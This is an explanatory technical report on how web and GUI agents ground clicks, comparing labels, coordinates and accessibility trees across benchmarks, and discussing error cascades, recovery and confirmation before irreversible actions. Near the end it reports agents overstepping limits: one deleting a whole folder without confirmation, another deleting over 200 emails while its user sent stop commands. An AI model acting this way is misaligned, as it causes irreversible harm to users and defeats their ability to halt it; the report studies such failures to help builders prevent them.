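*MEGA-GUI* (2025) adds a yes-or-no check before the click and notes that a stricter check catches more impossible instructions but also rejects more good ones. With a "Pay" button, a wrong refusal usually wastes a turn, while a wrong click may cost money. As with numbered lists, a builder can measure both errors by testing the agent on pages with and without the target.

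Sometimes a target becomes visible only after another interaction, such as closing a pop-up. *IGG* (2026) tests these cases. Models often identified the kind of interaction they needed but chose the wrong place or the wrong way to carry it out. Training on successful examples, followed by feedback from practice, reduced these errors across several model families. The benchmark uses mock-ups that behave the same way every time, unlike live websites.

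### Pages that move after the screenshot

A click point that was correct in the screenshot can miss its target if the page shifts before the agent clicks. Suppose a 60-pixel-tall banner loads at the top of the airline page while the model is computing its answer. The banner pushes the flight form's Search button down, so the button spans y = 472 to 520 instead of 412 to 460. The agent still clicks at (1040, 436), which is now 36 pixels above the button.

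If the page changes after the screenshot is taken, a click can miss its target but still look correct on the saved screenshot. To detect this error, the program can take another screenshot just before clicking and compare the area around the click point with the original. It can also compare the element at that point with the model's description, as it would for a numbered label. Slow models leave more time for the page to change. Waiting for the page to settle before taking the first screenshot should make these errors rarer.

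### From the pattern of misses to the cause

The table below combines Anthropic's guidance on offsets, near misses and wrong elements with tests drawn from the experiments above. It is most useful when you have a few dozen clicks on known targets spread across the screen.

| Pattern of misses | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset: every click is off by the same distance in the same direction | Wrong origin, such as page coordinates used on the whole display | Compare the offsets for two known buttons far apart |
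| Proportional offset: clicks are further off towards the right or the bottom | Wrong scale, from an unconverted grid or a resized screenshot | Convert the logged points to the other likely frames and count the hits again |
| Poor accuracy everywhere, with no clear direction | Screenshot too large for the model, or too small to show detail | Repeat with a screenshot of 1280 by 720 pixels |
| Scatter around small icons and checkboxes | Target too small in the image | Repeat on an enlarged crop |
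| Clicks on an element with similar text or looks | Ambiguous description or confusion between elements | Add a detail that only the target has |
| Clicks on the object named as a reference point | Failure to get from the reference object to the target | Name the target directly, or swap "left" and "right" and see whether the click moves |
| Misses concentrated in one part of the screen | Weak area | Scroll so that the same target appears elsewhere |
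| Misses only after zooming or a redesign | Reliance on the old layout | Run the same step on the old version of the page |
| The same point for unrelated tasks, often (0, 0) | Default answer or uncaught null click | Read the model's raw output |
| A plausible click although the target is not in the screenshot | Absent or hidden target | Remove the target from other screenshots and count how often the model still clicks |
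| Correct on the saved screenshot, wrong on the page | Page moved | Take a second screenshot just before the click |
| Outside the marked box, but with the intended result | Not an error | Carry out the click and compare the results |

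## Choosing between numbers, coordinates and a combination

The fairest way to compare formats is to keep the model, tasks and pages the same and change only how the agent names its target. Few tests do this fully, because changing the format usually also changes what the agent sees. An agent that picks an element from a text list has read the page's text, while one that gives coordinates has often received only a screenshot.

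### Drawn labels and text lists

In 2024, Zheng and colleagues compared three formats using GPT-4V. The model described its next action from a plain screenshot, then identified the element in one of these ways:

- It gave the element's text and type, and a program searched the page's code for a match. If several elements matched, the model chose among them.
- It read a number from a label drawn on the screenshot.
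- It chose from a lettered list that contained each element's HTML text.

The table shows how often both the element and the operation were right, on 30 tasks of each kind:

| Format | New tasks | New websites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described attributes | 16.1% | 12.1% | 19.0% |
| Drawn labels | 20.3% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| Text list | 39.1% | 32.7% | 42.0% |

When people matched GPT-4V's descriptions to elements by hand, the score on new tasks was 61.9%, so with every format, many steps failed even though GPT-4V had described them correctly.

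*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) found that drawn labels helped GPT-4V but not Google's Gemini Pro. The benchmark has 910 tasks that require looking at images, on a classifieds site, a shop and a copy of the forum Reddit. GPT-4V completed 16.4% of the tasks with labels and 15.1% with the accessibility tree, a difference of 12 tasks. Most of the gain came from the forum, where success rose from 12.4% to 17.1%. On the shopping site, GPT-4V did slightly worse with labels. Gemini Pro's overall score also fell slightly with labels, from 6.0% to 5.7%.

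The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they compared labels with different things. Both GPT-4V agents in VisualWebArena received a screenshot, image captions and some text describing the elements, so the test measured what labels add to text. In the test by Zheng and colleagues, labels replaced the text, so the agent had only a screenshot with numbers on it.

The lists of elements differed too. The script in VisualWebArena labelled every interactive element, whereas Zheng and colleagues labelled only a ranked shortlist that often lacked the target. Koh and colleagues attribute their gain to pages with many small images close together, where it is hard to tell elements apart in the accessibility tree. But on Mind2Web's crowded pages, GPT-4V often attached the wrong number to the right box. The scoring also differed. VisualWebArena scores whole tasks, so an agent can recover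 from a wrong click, while the Mind2Web test scores single steps.

### Adding coordinates to the comparison

Gou and colleagues extended the comparison to coordinates, using GPT-4 as the planner and a separate model to find each click point. They set their results beside the earlier ones for text lists and labels. This table counts only whether the element was right:

| Format | New tasks | New websites | New domains |
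|---|---|---|---|
| Text list | 46.4% | 38.0% | 42.4% |
| Drawn labels (30 tasks of each kind) | 29.6% | 20.1% | 27.0% |
| Coordinates from SeeClick | 29.7% | 28.5% | 30.7% |
| Coordinates from UGround | 45.1% | 44.7% | 44.6% |

Coordinates did about as well as the text list or much worse, depending on which model produced them. UGround stayed as accurate on unfamiliar websites, where the text list's accuracy fell by eight points. UGround had no ranking model that could remove the target beforehand.

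The results on live websites were less clear. With GPT-4 as the planner, the agent using UGround completed 23.1% of tasks, compared with 21.1% for an agent that chose from HTML elements. With GPT-4o, the UGround agent completed 19.2% and the HTML agent 22.1%. The HTML agent also had no screenshot, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the format.

On 116 Android tasks, an agent using GPT-4 completed 30.6% with a text list alone and 25.4% when it also received plain and labelled screenshots. With coordinates from UGround, the completion rate was 31.0%. Labels can therefore fail to help even when the agent also has the text list.

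### Newer models on the same tasks

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison. It has 2,910 short web tasks covering 97 kinds of component, such as date pickers, sliders and tables with filters. A person typically needs two steps for each task, and the agent has at most 20 turns. A program checks the final state of the page.

Three of the formats run in the same test program. In the first column below, the agent receives a screenshot and the accessibility tree and answers with an element's identifier. With drawn numbers, it receives a labelled screenshot and also answers with an identifier. With coordinates, it receives only the plain screenshot. The last column shows Browser Use, a separate framework that combines screenshots with DOM information and more tools.

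| Model | Tree with identifiers | Drawn numbers | Coordinates | Browser Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% | 87.1% | 85.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 77.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7% | 73.5% | 63.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1% | 78.5% | 48.9% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 74.7% | 77.1% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0% | 54.4% | 50.5% | 78.8% |

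The cleanest comparison is between numbers drawn on the screenshot and coordinates, because neither agent receives the page's text. GPT-5 mini did almost 30 points better with numbers, but GPT-5.4 did nearly seven points better with coordinates. Guan and colleagues suggest that labels help models that are weak at locating elements, but that for stronger models the clutter they add to the screenshot can outweigh the benefit.

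The best format can also change when a developer upgrades the model. GPT-5.4 mini scored 28 points higher than GPT-5 mini with coordinates, but four points lower with the tree. A developer who rejected coordinates after testing GPT-5 mini would have good reason to test them again with the newer model.

All six models did better with the text tree than with drawn numbers, by 2.5 to 4.6 points for five of them and by 22.6 for Qwen3-VL. This agrees with the 2024 result for text lists, although the gap is now much smaller for most models.

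Most of the pages use three popular component libraries, which may name their elements better than an average website does and so favour the tree. But Guan and colleagues note that their test program shows no mouse cursor and doesn't use the companies' own computer use tools, so models might do better in their native setups.

### Crowded pages, calendars and dragging

Clutter harmed agents that used coordinates far more than agents with the tree. Moderate clutter around the component lowered success by 14.3 points on average for the first group, compared with 0.2 points for the second. Tight spacing lowered it by 13.6 and 4.5 points respectively.

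The better format for GPT-5.4 depended on how cluttered the page was. With nothing else on the page, it completed 86.1% of tasks with coordinates and 81.6% with the tree. With moderate clutter, it completed 72.6% with coordinates and 82.3% with the tree. A builder who tests on a clean page could therefore pick the wrong format for a busy one.

The kind of component mattered as well. These are averages over the six models:

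| Component | Tree with identifiers | Drawn numbers | Coordinates | Browser Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and times | 76.2% | 65.8% | 59.4% | 83.4% |
| Dragging and workspaces | 72.1% | 31.8% | 57.4% | 29.7% |
| Continuous values, such as sliders | 53.8% | 53.9% | 56.2% | 74.0% |
| Advanced editors | 67.8% | 49.7% | 46.4% | 83.6% |

The airline page's calendar belongs to the first row, where coordinates did worst. Dragging is the main weakness of Browser Use, whose actions on DOM elements can't reproduce some real mouse drags. Drawn numbers also did badly at dragging, possibly because the program numbers only interactive elements, and the place to drop something often isn't interactive.

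Sliders were about equally hard in all three formats that share a test program. Guan and colleagues found that agents usually located the right slider but couldn't move it to the right value. Changing how the agent identifies the slider doesn't address that problem.

Across all components, 123 tasks usually succeeded with the tree and usually failed with coordinates, while only 52 did the opposite. Adding coordinates to an agent that uses the tree might help it complete some of those 52.

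### When marks get in the way

Jahin and Parvez tested labels under the easiest possible conditions. For each pair of instructions in GUI-Primitives, they drew a numbered mark on just the two possible targets and asked the model for a number instead of a click point:

| Model | Click point, no marks | Two marks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22% | 57% |
| OS-Atlas-Base-7B | 10% | 52% |
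| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31% | 40% |

These gains are far larger than an agent could expect on a real page, because the marks rule out all unmarked elements. Guessing between two marks would score about 50%, so OS-Atlas's gain may come mostly from having fewer elements to choose from.

The gain for Opus 4.7 wasn't statistically significant. Jahin and Parvez suggest that the model already locates elements in the unmarked image in much the same way. That doesn't explain a score below chance, but some of its answers may not have matched either mark.

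Marks made it much harder for Qwen2.5-VL to find an item by its position in a list. Without marks, it found the first or second item 81% of the time. With marks, its accuracy fell by 32.4 points, to about the level of guessing. Jahin and Parvez attribute this to the extra step of translating a position into a mark. The program also shuffled the marks, so the first item could be numbered 2. The model may have confused an item's position with its mark, much as WebVoyager confused calendar dates with labels.

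Builders have reason to compare labelled and unlabelled screenshots on steps the agent already gets right, because an average gain can hide losses on lists, calendars and other elements that have their own numbers.

### Agents that use both

A hybrid agent reads both the page's structure and the screenshot, and some hybrids can also act by either element reference or coordinates. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a web agent whose actions take either an element reference from the latest observation or a point in the viewport.

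Browser Use scored highest with all six models on the component tasks, beating the average of the other three agents by 7.8 to 18.2 points. Part of that lead comes from Browser Use being allowed up to four actions per turn, or 80 per task, while the other agents were allowed 20 per task.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Act*, let the agent connect the two views only where it needs to. Instead of labelling the whole page, the agent can ask the program to

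- draw the box of one DOM element on the screenshot;
- list the DOM elements inside a region of the screenshot;
- register a visible target that the DOM list lacks, by drawing a box around it and giving it a temporary identifier;
- save a short note about an element for later turns.

On the airline page, an agent could outline element 31 and check that it is the Search button beside the date field before clicking. None of these requests changes the page.

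This raised Gemini 3 Pro's success rate on VisualWebArena to 61.2%, from 54.1% with an ordinary hybrid that received DOM text and a fully labelled screenshot. On the forum, however, the rate fell from 48.7% to 45.0%. The small open model Qwen3-VL-8B dropped from 24.6% to 18.0% when Li and colleagues only described the new actions in its prompt, but it reached 32.9% after training on examples of their use. Training on similar tasks without these checks gave only 22.3%, so ordinary practice doesn't explain the gain.

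They also compared screenshots alone with the ordinary hybrid. Qwen3-VL-8B completed 18.5% of tasks using coordinates and 24.6% using DOM text and labels. The order was again reversed on the forum, where it completed 20.0% with coordinates and 10.0% with labels. GPT-4V had gained most from labels on that forum, another sign that a format's results don't carry over reliably from one model to another.

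### Tokens and time

Raw HTML uses far more tokens than a screenshot or an accessibility tree. Zheng and colleagues found that pages in the three Mind2Web test sets averaged 91,000 to 123,000 tokens of HTML, 21 to 30 times as many as the page's image. Anthropic puts a screenshot at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, depending on resolution. Enomoto and colleagues describe the accessibility tree as a compact view that focuses mainly on interactive elements, and on a simple page it can use fewer tokens than a screenshot.

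The cost becomes impractical for very large pages. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) notes that a DOM tree can exceed a million tokens and estimates that a 20-step task on such pages could cost about $40 with GPT-4.1. Screenshots also accumulate because agents often keep earlier ones, and Anthropic warns that they can fill a 200,000-token input in well under 100 turns.

The number of turns matters as much as the resources each one uses. GPT-5 mini completed 66.6% of the component tasks in no more steps than a person when it had the tree, but only 19.0% when it used coordinates. Its successful tasks with coordinates took 71.8 seconds on average, 21.5 times as long as a person needed. The fastest pairing of model and method, GPT-5.4 mini with drawn numbers, took 3.7 times as long as a person. GPT-5.4 completed more tasks with coordinates than with the tree, but it matched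 a person's step count less often with coordinates (48.1% against 56.5%).

Extra checks also take time. Li and colleagues' probing method increased Gemini 3 Flash's average time per task from 380 to 433 seconds. The trained Qwen model went from 203 to 244 seconds, although it performed almost a third fewer browser actions.

### Targets that one format can't reach

An agent can use coordinates to click visible targets that a numbered list lacks, such as shapes on a canvas or points on a map. Li and colleagues tested incomplete lists by randomly removing 30% of the interactive elements from the DOM text and the labels, leaving the screenshot intact. The ordinary hybrid using Qwen3-VL-8B completed 16.0% of tasks, down from 24.6%. The trained probing agent completed 27.1%, but only 22.3% when it couldn't register missing targets.

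On a smaller set of intact VisualWebArena pages, adding a fallback for elements missing from the list raised success by only 0.3 percentage points, from 31.6% to 31.9%. The fallback is therefore most useful on sites where the list often lacks the target.

Agents that use screen coordinates have less trouble with textless icons than agents that choose from a text list. On the web part of ScreenSpot, a set of single-step instructions, the newer 7-billion-parameter version of UGround located 84.0% of icons and similar controls and 90.9% of text elements. Numbered labels can also work for icons if the program keeps unnamed elements in its list.

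Numbered labels are harder to add to embedded frames that come from another website, as many payment forms do. The browser prevents a script on the outer page from reading the contents of these frames, so a numbering program has to handle each one separately. A click at screen coordinates can still reach a button inside the frame.

Text lists work better for targets outside the screenshot. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) gives the example of a button below the visible part of the page. An agent that relies on vision may have to scroll first, while one that reads the DOM can consider the button immediately if its list covers the whole page. Anthropic recommends using the keyboard, JavaScript or direct changes to the DOM for dropdown menus that a browser screenshot doesn't capture.

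References are safer than coordinates when elements move on the page. A reference still identifies the element after it moves, and if the reference has expired, the program can report an error. For recorded workflows, Anthropic advises storing both a selector and coordinates for each click. The selector is more reliable when the layout changes, and the coordinates give the agent a visual fallback if the selector stops working. The recording should also include the viewport's size so that the program can rescale the coordinates.

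### A format for each kind of page

In this table, "measured" means a test compared the formats on the same tasks, and "reasoned" means the advice follows from how the formats work.

| Page or model | Format to try first | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary page, model not yet tested | Accessibility tree with identifiers, plus a screenshot | Measured: beat drawn numbers and coordinates for five of six models |
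| Uncluttered page, model that clicks accurately | Coordinates | Measured, but they came out ahead only for GPT-5.4 |
| Crowded or tightly spaced page | Tree with identifiers | Measured |
| Model that is weak with coordinates | Tree with identifiers | Measured: a gain of 34 points for GPT-5 mini |
| Calendar or advanced editor | Hybrid with DOM tools | Measured, though the hybrid could take more actions |
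| Dragging | Tree with identifiers, then coordinates | Measured |
| List that often lacks the target | Hybrid that can register visible targets | Measured by removing elements at random |
| Canvas or map | Coordinates | Reasoned: the page's structure has no entry to number |
| Icons without names | Coordinates, or numbers drawn on the screenshot | Reasoned from the failure of text ranking on such icons |
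| Frame from another website | Coordinates, unless the program can number the frame | Reasoned |
| Target below the visible part of the page | Text list of the whole page | Reasoned |
| Page that shifts while loading | References that expire with an error | Reasoned |
| Recorded workflow | Selector, with coordinates as a fallback | Reasoned |

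## What a wrong click does to the rest of the task

A wrong click may waste one of the agent's turns or cost the user the price of a flight. The result depends on what the click lands on and whether the agent notices the mistake.

### From a lost turn to an unwanted ticket

In the mildest case, the wrong click does nothing. The agent aims for the flight form's Search button but clicks 10 pixels past its right edge, on a blank part of the page, so the next screenshot shows the same form. If the agent notices, it has lost one turn. Otherwise it may wait for results that will never load, or click the same blank spot again.

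A wrong click can also take the agent to a harmless page. If the agent clicks the header's Search button, the site opens an empty list of help articles. The agent can go back, but some sites clear a form when the user leaves it. The agent may then have to enter both cities and the date again, and it could misclick while doing so.

A wrong click is harder to detect when the page responds as the agent expects. Suppose the agent aims for 12 June but selects 11 June. The calendar closes, and the agent records that it has set the date to 12 June. It then clicks the correct Search button and gets a normal list of flights to Denver. The date field shows 11 June, but the agent has no particular reason to read it, so it reports a flight on the wrong day.

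Finally, the click may do something irreversible. Suppose the results page has "Details" and "Buy now" side by side, and the user has saved a card with the airline. An agent that aims for "Details" and hits "Buy now" may have bought a ticket. If the user asked for a booking, the false belief about the date can also lead the agent to pay for the wrong flight, even when it clicks the button it meant to click. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action limits every later correction. To change the date after the purchase, the agent has to cancel the ticket, if the airline allows that.

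Even a minor wrong click can end a task. *SHIELDA* (2025), a framework for handling agents' errors, cites a shopping task in which the agent clicked a "favorite" icon instead of a nearby product category image. A person could easily undo that, but the agent never recovered.

### How misses add up

Suppose a task takes ten clicks, the agent grounds each one correctly 97% of the time, and every miss is fatal. The share of tasks that survive is 0.97¹⁰, or 74%. If the agent notices and repairs half of its misses, only 1.5% of clicks are fatal, and 0.985¹⁰, or 86%, of tasks survive. In general,

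surviving tasks = (1 − m × (1 − r))ⁿ

where m is the share of clicks that miss, r is the share of misses that the agent repairs, and n is the number of clicks. For 20 clicks, the two results are 54% and 74%. Repairing half the misses therefore lets the agent take on tasks twice as long at about the same risk.

The formula assumes that misses are independent, meaning that one miss doesn't change the chance of another. This assumption fails when an agent repeats the same miss. Suppose the agent notices every miss and retries the click once. If the retry had an independent 3% chance of missing, both attempts would fail on only 0.09% of clicks, and every click would eventually land in 99% of ten-click tasks. But if the cause of the first miss also causes the second, retrying doesn't help and the figure stays at 74%.

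An agent can miss the same target repeatedly. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was trying to set the line spacing in a document and repeatedly clicked the buttons next to the right one. Han's agent, which clicked the same dropdown nine times, had a similar problem.

Misses can also cluster on certain pages, which may make the formula underestimate task success. For example, an agent might miss exactly three of its ten clicks on every task with a calendar and never miss elsewhere. If a tenth of its tasks have calendars, its average accuracy is still 97%, but 90% of its tasks have no misses. A builder can't predict task success from average click accuracy alone.

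### Longer tasks

Zheng and colleagues ran SeeAct on 90 tasks on live websites. It completed 37.8% of them when it chose elements from a text list, and 51.1% when people identified the elements it had described. They grouped the tasks by the number of actions a person had needed (37 tasks took 1 to 4 actions, 35 took 5 to 9, and 18 took 10 to 18) and found a wider gap on longer tasks. They attribute this to grounding errors cascading into later steps.

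The gap would widen at first even if misses were independent. At 97% accuracy per click, an agent with perfect planning would fail 9% of three-click tasks, 19% of seven-click tasks and 35% of 14-click tasks. So the widening gap doesn't show that one miss makes the next more likely. The group with the longest tasks is also so small that a single task changes its success rate by more than five percentage points.

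Many steps that an evaluator would mark wrong did not prevent SeeAct from completing the task. SeeAct completed only 3.3% of the same 90 tasks on saved copies of the pages, where every step had to match a recorded demonstration. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference from the live result mainly to tasks that have more than one valid route. Recovery from mistakes may also have contributed. In one example, GPT-4V noticed that a phone number was in the wrong format and described how to correct it.

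### Actions that change nothing

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* counted actions that left the page unchanged during tasks on live websites. For gpt-5-nano, which read each page as text, these made up 34.2% of all actions. The share was 25.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Repeating the same action more than three times accounted for 10.4% of gpt-5-nano's failures.

Neither figure measures only mis-grounding. A click on a tab that is already open changes nothing, even if the agent hit the tab it meant to. An agent may also press the right Search button four times because it hasn't noticed that the date field is empty, which is a planning error. The count of unchanged pages also leaves out every miss that does change the page, such as selecting 11 June. The two figures can't be added together, because one is a share of actions and the other is a share of failures.

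### How often agents recover

Bu and colleagues tested recovery on desktop software. They collected failed runs from 12 agents, and experts identified the action that had caused each failure. A program then replayed the run through that action, sometimes with several of the steps that followed, and another agent took over. The average success rate depended on the kind of error:

| Error | Tasks completed afterwards |
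|---|---|
| Wrong button or menu item | 43.1% |
| Action with no effect | 42.6% |
| Right action, but an inaccurate click or drag | 35.2% |
| Wrong file, cell range, column or slide | 12.7% |

Clicking the wrong button often opens something plainly out of place, but work on the wrong file can look like normal progress, as can a search for flights on 11 June. This may be why agents so rarely recovered from choosing the wrong file.

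If an agent repaired 35.2% of its misses, the formula above would give 82% survival over ten clicks at 97% accuracy. The true repair rate may be higher, because every test case came from a failed run and errors that agents fix easily are probably underrepresented. Some agents may also have repaired the error and then failed the task for another reason.

The longer an error goes uncorrected, the harder it is to recover from. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 46.1% of tasks when it took control one step after the error, but only 33.5% when it took control five steps after. By then the software is further from where it should be, and the agent's history contains more steps based on the mistake.

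Noticing the error is not enough either. GPT-5.1 recognised about 34% of the errors when it took over, whether it chose its own click points or used a separate grounding model. When it took over one step after the error, it completed 16.5% of tasks with its own click points and 44.2% with the grounding model. A better grounding model would help on any task, but the comparison also suggests that an agent that clicks inaccurately has trouble correcting its errors.

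In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents can return to the state before an error. They took successful runs, pushed the agent off course, and let it continue. A recovery counted only if the screen matched the earlier state and the remaining actions of the original run still completed the task. Agents rarely went back unprompted, and the open model EvoCUA-32B did so less than 1% of the time on average. Explicitly telling agents to restore the earlier state raised the recovery rate by an average of about 18 percentage points across the models.

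This definition of recovery is strict. The test wouldn't count an agent as recovered if it reopened the airline's calendar and selected 12 June, because that corrects the mistake without restoring the earlier page.

Adding a recovery step had little effect on whole tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. With only two runs of each, both changes could be due to chance. But Bang and colleagues found that an agent may wrongly assume it has restored a state, which could explain the fall. One agent scrolled to find a font in a menu that a terminal window had covered.

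Most of these tasks were not on websites, where the back button makes it easy to return to an earlier page. But going back doesn't reliably empty a shopping basket, and it can't unsend a message.

### Checks after a click

The simplest check is to compare the page's address, elements, field contents and screenshot before and after the click. The program should read the fields separately, because text typed into a field doesn't necessarily appear in the page's HTML. If nothing has changed after a reasonable wait, the click probably missed or had no effect. A change is much weaker evidence that the click was right, because an advert may have rotated or the wrong page may have opened.

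A stronger check tests for a result that the agent stated in advance. Before clicking 12 June, the agent writes that the departure field should read "12 June" afterwards, and the program reads the field after the click. The two checks differ most on clicks that change the page:

| Result of the wrong click | Does comparing the pages reveal it? | Does testing the expected result reveal it? | Repair |
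|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Try another way of pressing the button |
| The header's search opens | No, because the page changed | Yes, because no flights appear | Go back and check the form |
| 11 June selected | No, because the calendar closed | Yes, if the test includes the date | Reopen the calendar |
| Ticket bought | No, because the page changed | Yes, but too late | Cancel, if possible |

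*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* applies a test of this kind to each subgoal rather than each click. A model reads the page and the action history and judges whether the agent has achieved the subgoal. After repeated failures, the agent makes a new plan, either continuing from the last successful subgoal or starting over. One round of this improved gpt-5-nano's results substantially but gave Gemini 2.5 Flash little benefit. For a simple fact like a date, it is safer to have the program compare the values exactly, because the judging model can misread the page too.

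Neither check helps in time if the agent sends several actions at once. If its click on the departure city field lands on the site-search box, it then types "Boston" into the search box. Anthropic recommends batching actions only when they don't depend on each other's visual results, and advises against it when a miss would require a new plan.

When the agent detects a miss, it should try another method instead of repeating the click. On the airline page, it could type the date into the field, or move to the Search button with the Tab key and press Enter. Anthropic's suggested summary for shortening a long history includes the approaches that failed, so that the agent doesn't try them again. Google's sample instructions tell the agent to ask the user to take over if it is stuck in a loop.

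Before retrying a click, the agent needs to make sure that the first one failed. A slow "Pay" button may already have registered the click, and pressing it again could pay twice. A second click on a checkbox undoes the first.

Agents can also spend too much effort looking for mistakes. Bu and colleagues varied the share of training examples that showed an agent reflecting on an error. When the share was 10%, the trained model completed 21.4% of tasks on OSWorld, a desktop benchmark. When it was 30%, the model completed 14.8%, fewer than when it was trained without such examples.

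### Confirmation before irreversible actions

For purchases, messages and deletions, the check has to come before the click. Anthropic recommends that the agent ask the user before it submits a form, buys something, sends a message or modifies data. Under Google's sample instructions, the agent fills in all the details first, then stops to ask before the final click on a button such as "Send" or "Confirm Purchase". Google's system can also attach a safety decision that requires the user's approval for an action or blocks it.

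An instruction to ask first works only if the agent correctly identifies what it is about to click. An agent that aims for "Details" but hits "Buy now" has no reason to ask. The program should therefore look up the element at the click point before clicking, and pause if its text or function suggests a purchase, a message or a deletion. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) warns that an agent will treat "Confirm Delete" just like "Next" unless something classifies actions by whether they can be undone. A rule based on text would still miss an unnamed bin icon, so the program could also pause at unnamed elements on pages where a mistake could do serious harm.

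The browser is a better source for this lookup than a second model, which can make grounding errors of its own. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) describes a checking model that diverted an agent from a correct click because it expected the click to open the "Window" menu, when it would have opened the "Slide" menu.

The confirmation message should show the route, date and price that appear on the checkout page. If the program takes the date from the agent's notes instead, it will ask the user to approve a flight on 12 June and then buy one for 11 June. After the user approves, the agent should take a new screenshot before it continues, as Google advises, because the page may have changed.

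Most of the evidence on irreversible harm concerns agents that carried out the action they intended. In one test in *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instruction changed from archiving a single file to permanently deleting everything in a folder, and Gemini 3 Flash deleted it all without asking for confirmation. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examined 695 cases of failed interaction between people and AI systems and found 42 in which the people affected had no effective way to repair the outcome. It also describes an agent that deleted more than 200 emails while its user sent stop commands from a phone, and she had to get to her computer to end the process.

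None of these figures measures how often misclicks cause harm. Tests on live websites tend not to measure this because they block harmful actions. Zheng and colleagues, for example, checked every action before SeeAct carried it out, so that the agent couldn't place an order. On a copy of a site with fake payments, a builder can let the clicks through and count how often the agent buys, sends or deletes something it didn't mean to.

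## Measuring grounding by itself

To test grounding without the rest of an agent, an evaluator gives a model one screenshot and one instruction that names the target, such as "the Search button in the flight form". The model returns a click point, and a program checks whether the point falls inside the target's bounding box. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *SeeClick*, call the resulting score click accuracy:

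click accuracy = (items whose click point is inside the marked box) / (all items)

If the target is the flight form's Search button, a click at its centre passes. A click 10 pixels past its right edge fails, and so does a click on the header's Search button.

### Building a test

Each item needs a screenshot, an instruction and a marked target. For ScreenSpot, the first widely used test of this kind, Cheng and colleagues asked four graduate students to capture screens during ordinary use, draw boxes around elements people often click, and write a command for each. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents a later test, OSWorld-G, which was made more slowly, at about half an hour per item. Annotators who knew the software well tried out doubtful cases in the real program and revised the items over several rounds.

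The instruction has to identify a single action on the screen shown. "Click Search" doesn't do that on the airline page. Jahin and Parvez asked five people whether each instruction in a sample was unambiguous and kept those that at least three approved, which removed 11 of 196. Another common ambiguity arises when an icon has a text label nearby. In PointerBench, Sacco and colleagues explicitly ask for the icon when it is the target, so that the label isn't an equally good answer.

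Several elements may perform the same action. To open the airline's calendar, a user could click the date field, a calendar icon inside it or the field's linked label, so the test should accept all three. Yuan and colleagues automated the search for these alternatives on live web pages. Their program clicks a grid of points, records what each click does (such as the address it opens or the change on the page) and blocks requests that would alter the site's data. Every point with the same result as the target counts as correct.

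The method can mistakenly treat different elements as interchangeable. On one page, it did this with the "Delete" links for three different labels, which all opened the same confirmation dialog. A builder should check by hand any elements that delete, send or buy.

Some test items should have no target. OSWorld-G has 54 of these, such as an instruction to open Firefox on a screen without a Firefox icon. Eight of the 13 models that Xie and colleagues tested never refused correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused 38.9% of the time. The researchers' own JEDI models refused 7.4% of the time, although their training data included 2.6 million instructions paired with unrelated screenshots.

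An unrelated screenshot is also unrealistically easy. A more realistic test for a web agent is the airline page before the flight form has loaded, with the header's Search button still visible. Results should list the score on refusal items separately. These 54 items make up under 10% of OSWorld-G, so a model that never refuses could still score 90% overall, while a model that refuses everything would get all 54 right.

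The prompt should state the screenshot's size and the coordinate frame, and the evaluator should check that the answers use that frame. Some capable models scored near zero on PointerBench because of a frame mismatch. The evaluator should also record whether the model could zoom in and how much it could reason. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 67.5% on PointerBench with reasoning turned off and 77.7% with a medium reasoning budget.

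### ScreenSpot, its successors and OSWorld-G

The scores below are the highest in two large comparisons from 2026, one by Tian and colleagues and one in *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, which introduces an agent from Alibaba.

| Test | Items | Share of web pages | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot | 1,272 | About a third | 93.3% (UI-Venus-2-9B) |
| ScreenSpot-V2 | 1,272 | About a third | 97.5% (Qwen-UI-Agent) |
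| ScreenSpot-Pro | 1,581 | None | 76.6%, or 81.5% with zooming (Qwen-UI-Agent) |
| OSWorld-G, items with a target box | 510 | Some, within desktop screenshots | 78.2% (UI-Venus-2-9B) |
| OSWorld-G with reworded instructions | 564 | Some, within desktop screenshots | 78.5% (Qwen-UI-Agent) |

ScreenSpot covers phones, desktop computers and websites. Its few hundred web items are a narrow sample of the web because they come from the handful of sites in WebArena, which include a shop, a forum and a site for software developers.

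ScreenSpot-V2 is a corrected edition of ScreenSpot. In *OS-ATLAS*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) fixed spelling mistakes, instructions that referred to missing elements, and misplaced boxes. Yuan and colleagues report that the corrections changed 11.3% of the items. All 16 models that Tian and colleagues compared scored 1.7 to 3.0 points higher on the corrected edition, so scores on the two editions can't be compared directly.

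*ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025) tests grounding in software for programming, creative work, engineering, scientific analysis and office work, and in operating systems. Its screenshots average 3267 by 1727 pixels and go up to 6016 by 3384, according to *FocusUI* (2026). Xie and colleagues object that such extreme resolutions are rare in ordinary computing and make the test artificially hard.

Xie and colleagues' own OSWorld-G uses ordinary screen sizes, up to 1920 by 1080 pixels. The screenshots come from earlier agents' attempts at OSWorld tasks, some of which involve websites. They report scores by skill, such as matching text, recognising icons, understanding the layout or placing a cursor between two characters. These scores don't show how well a model handles web pages.

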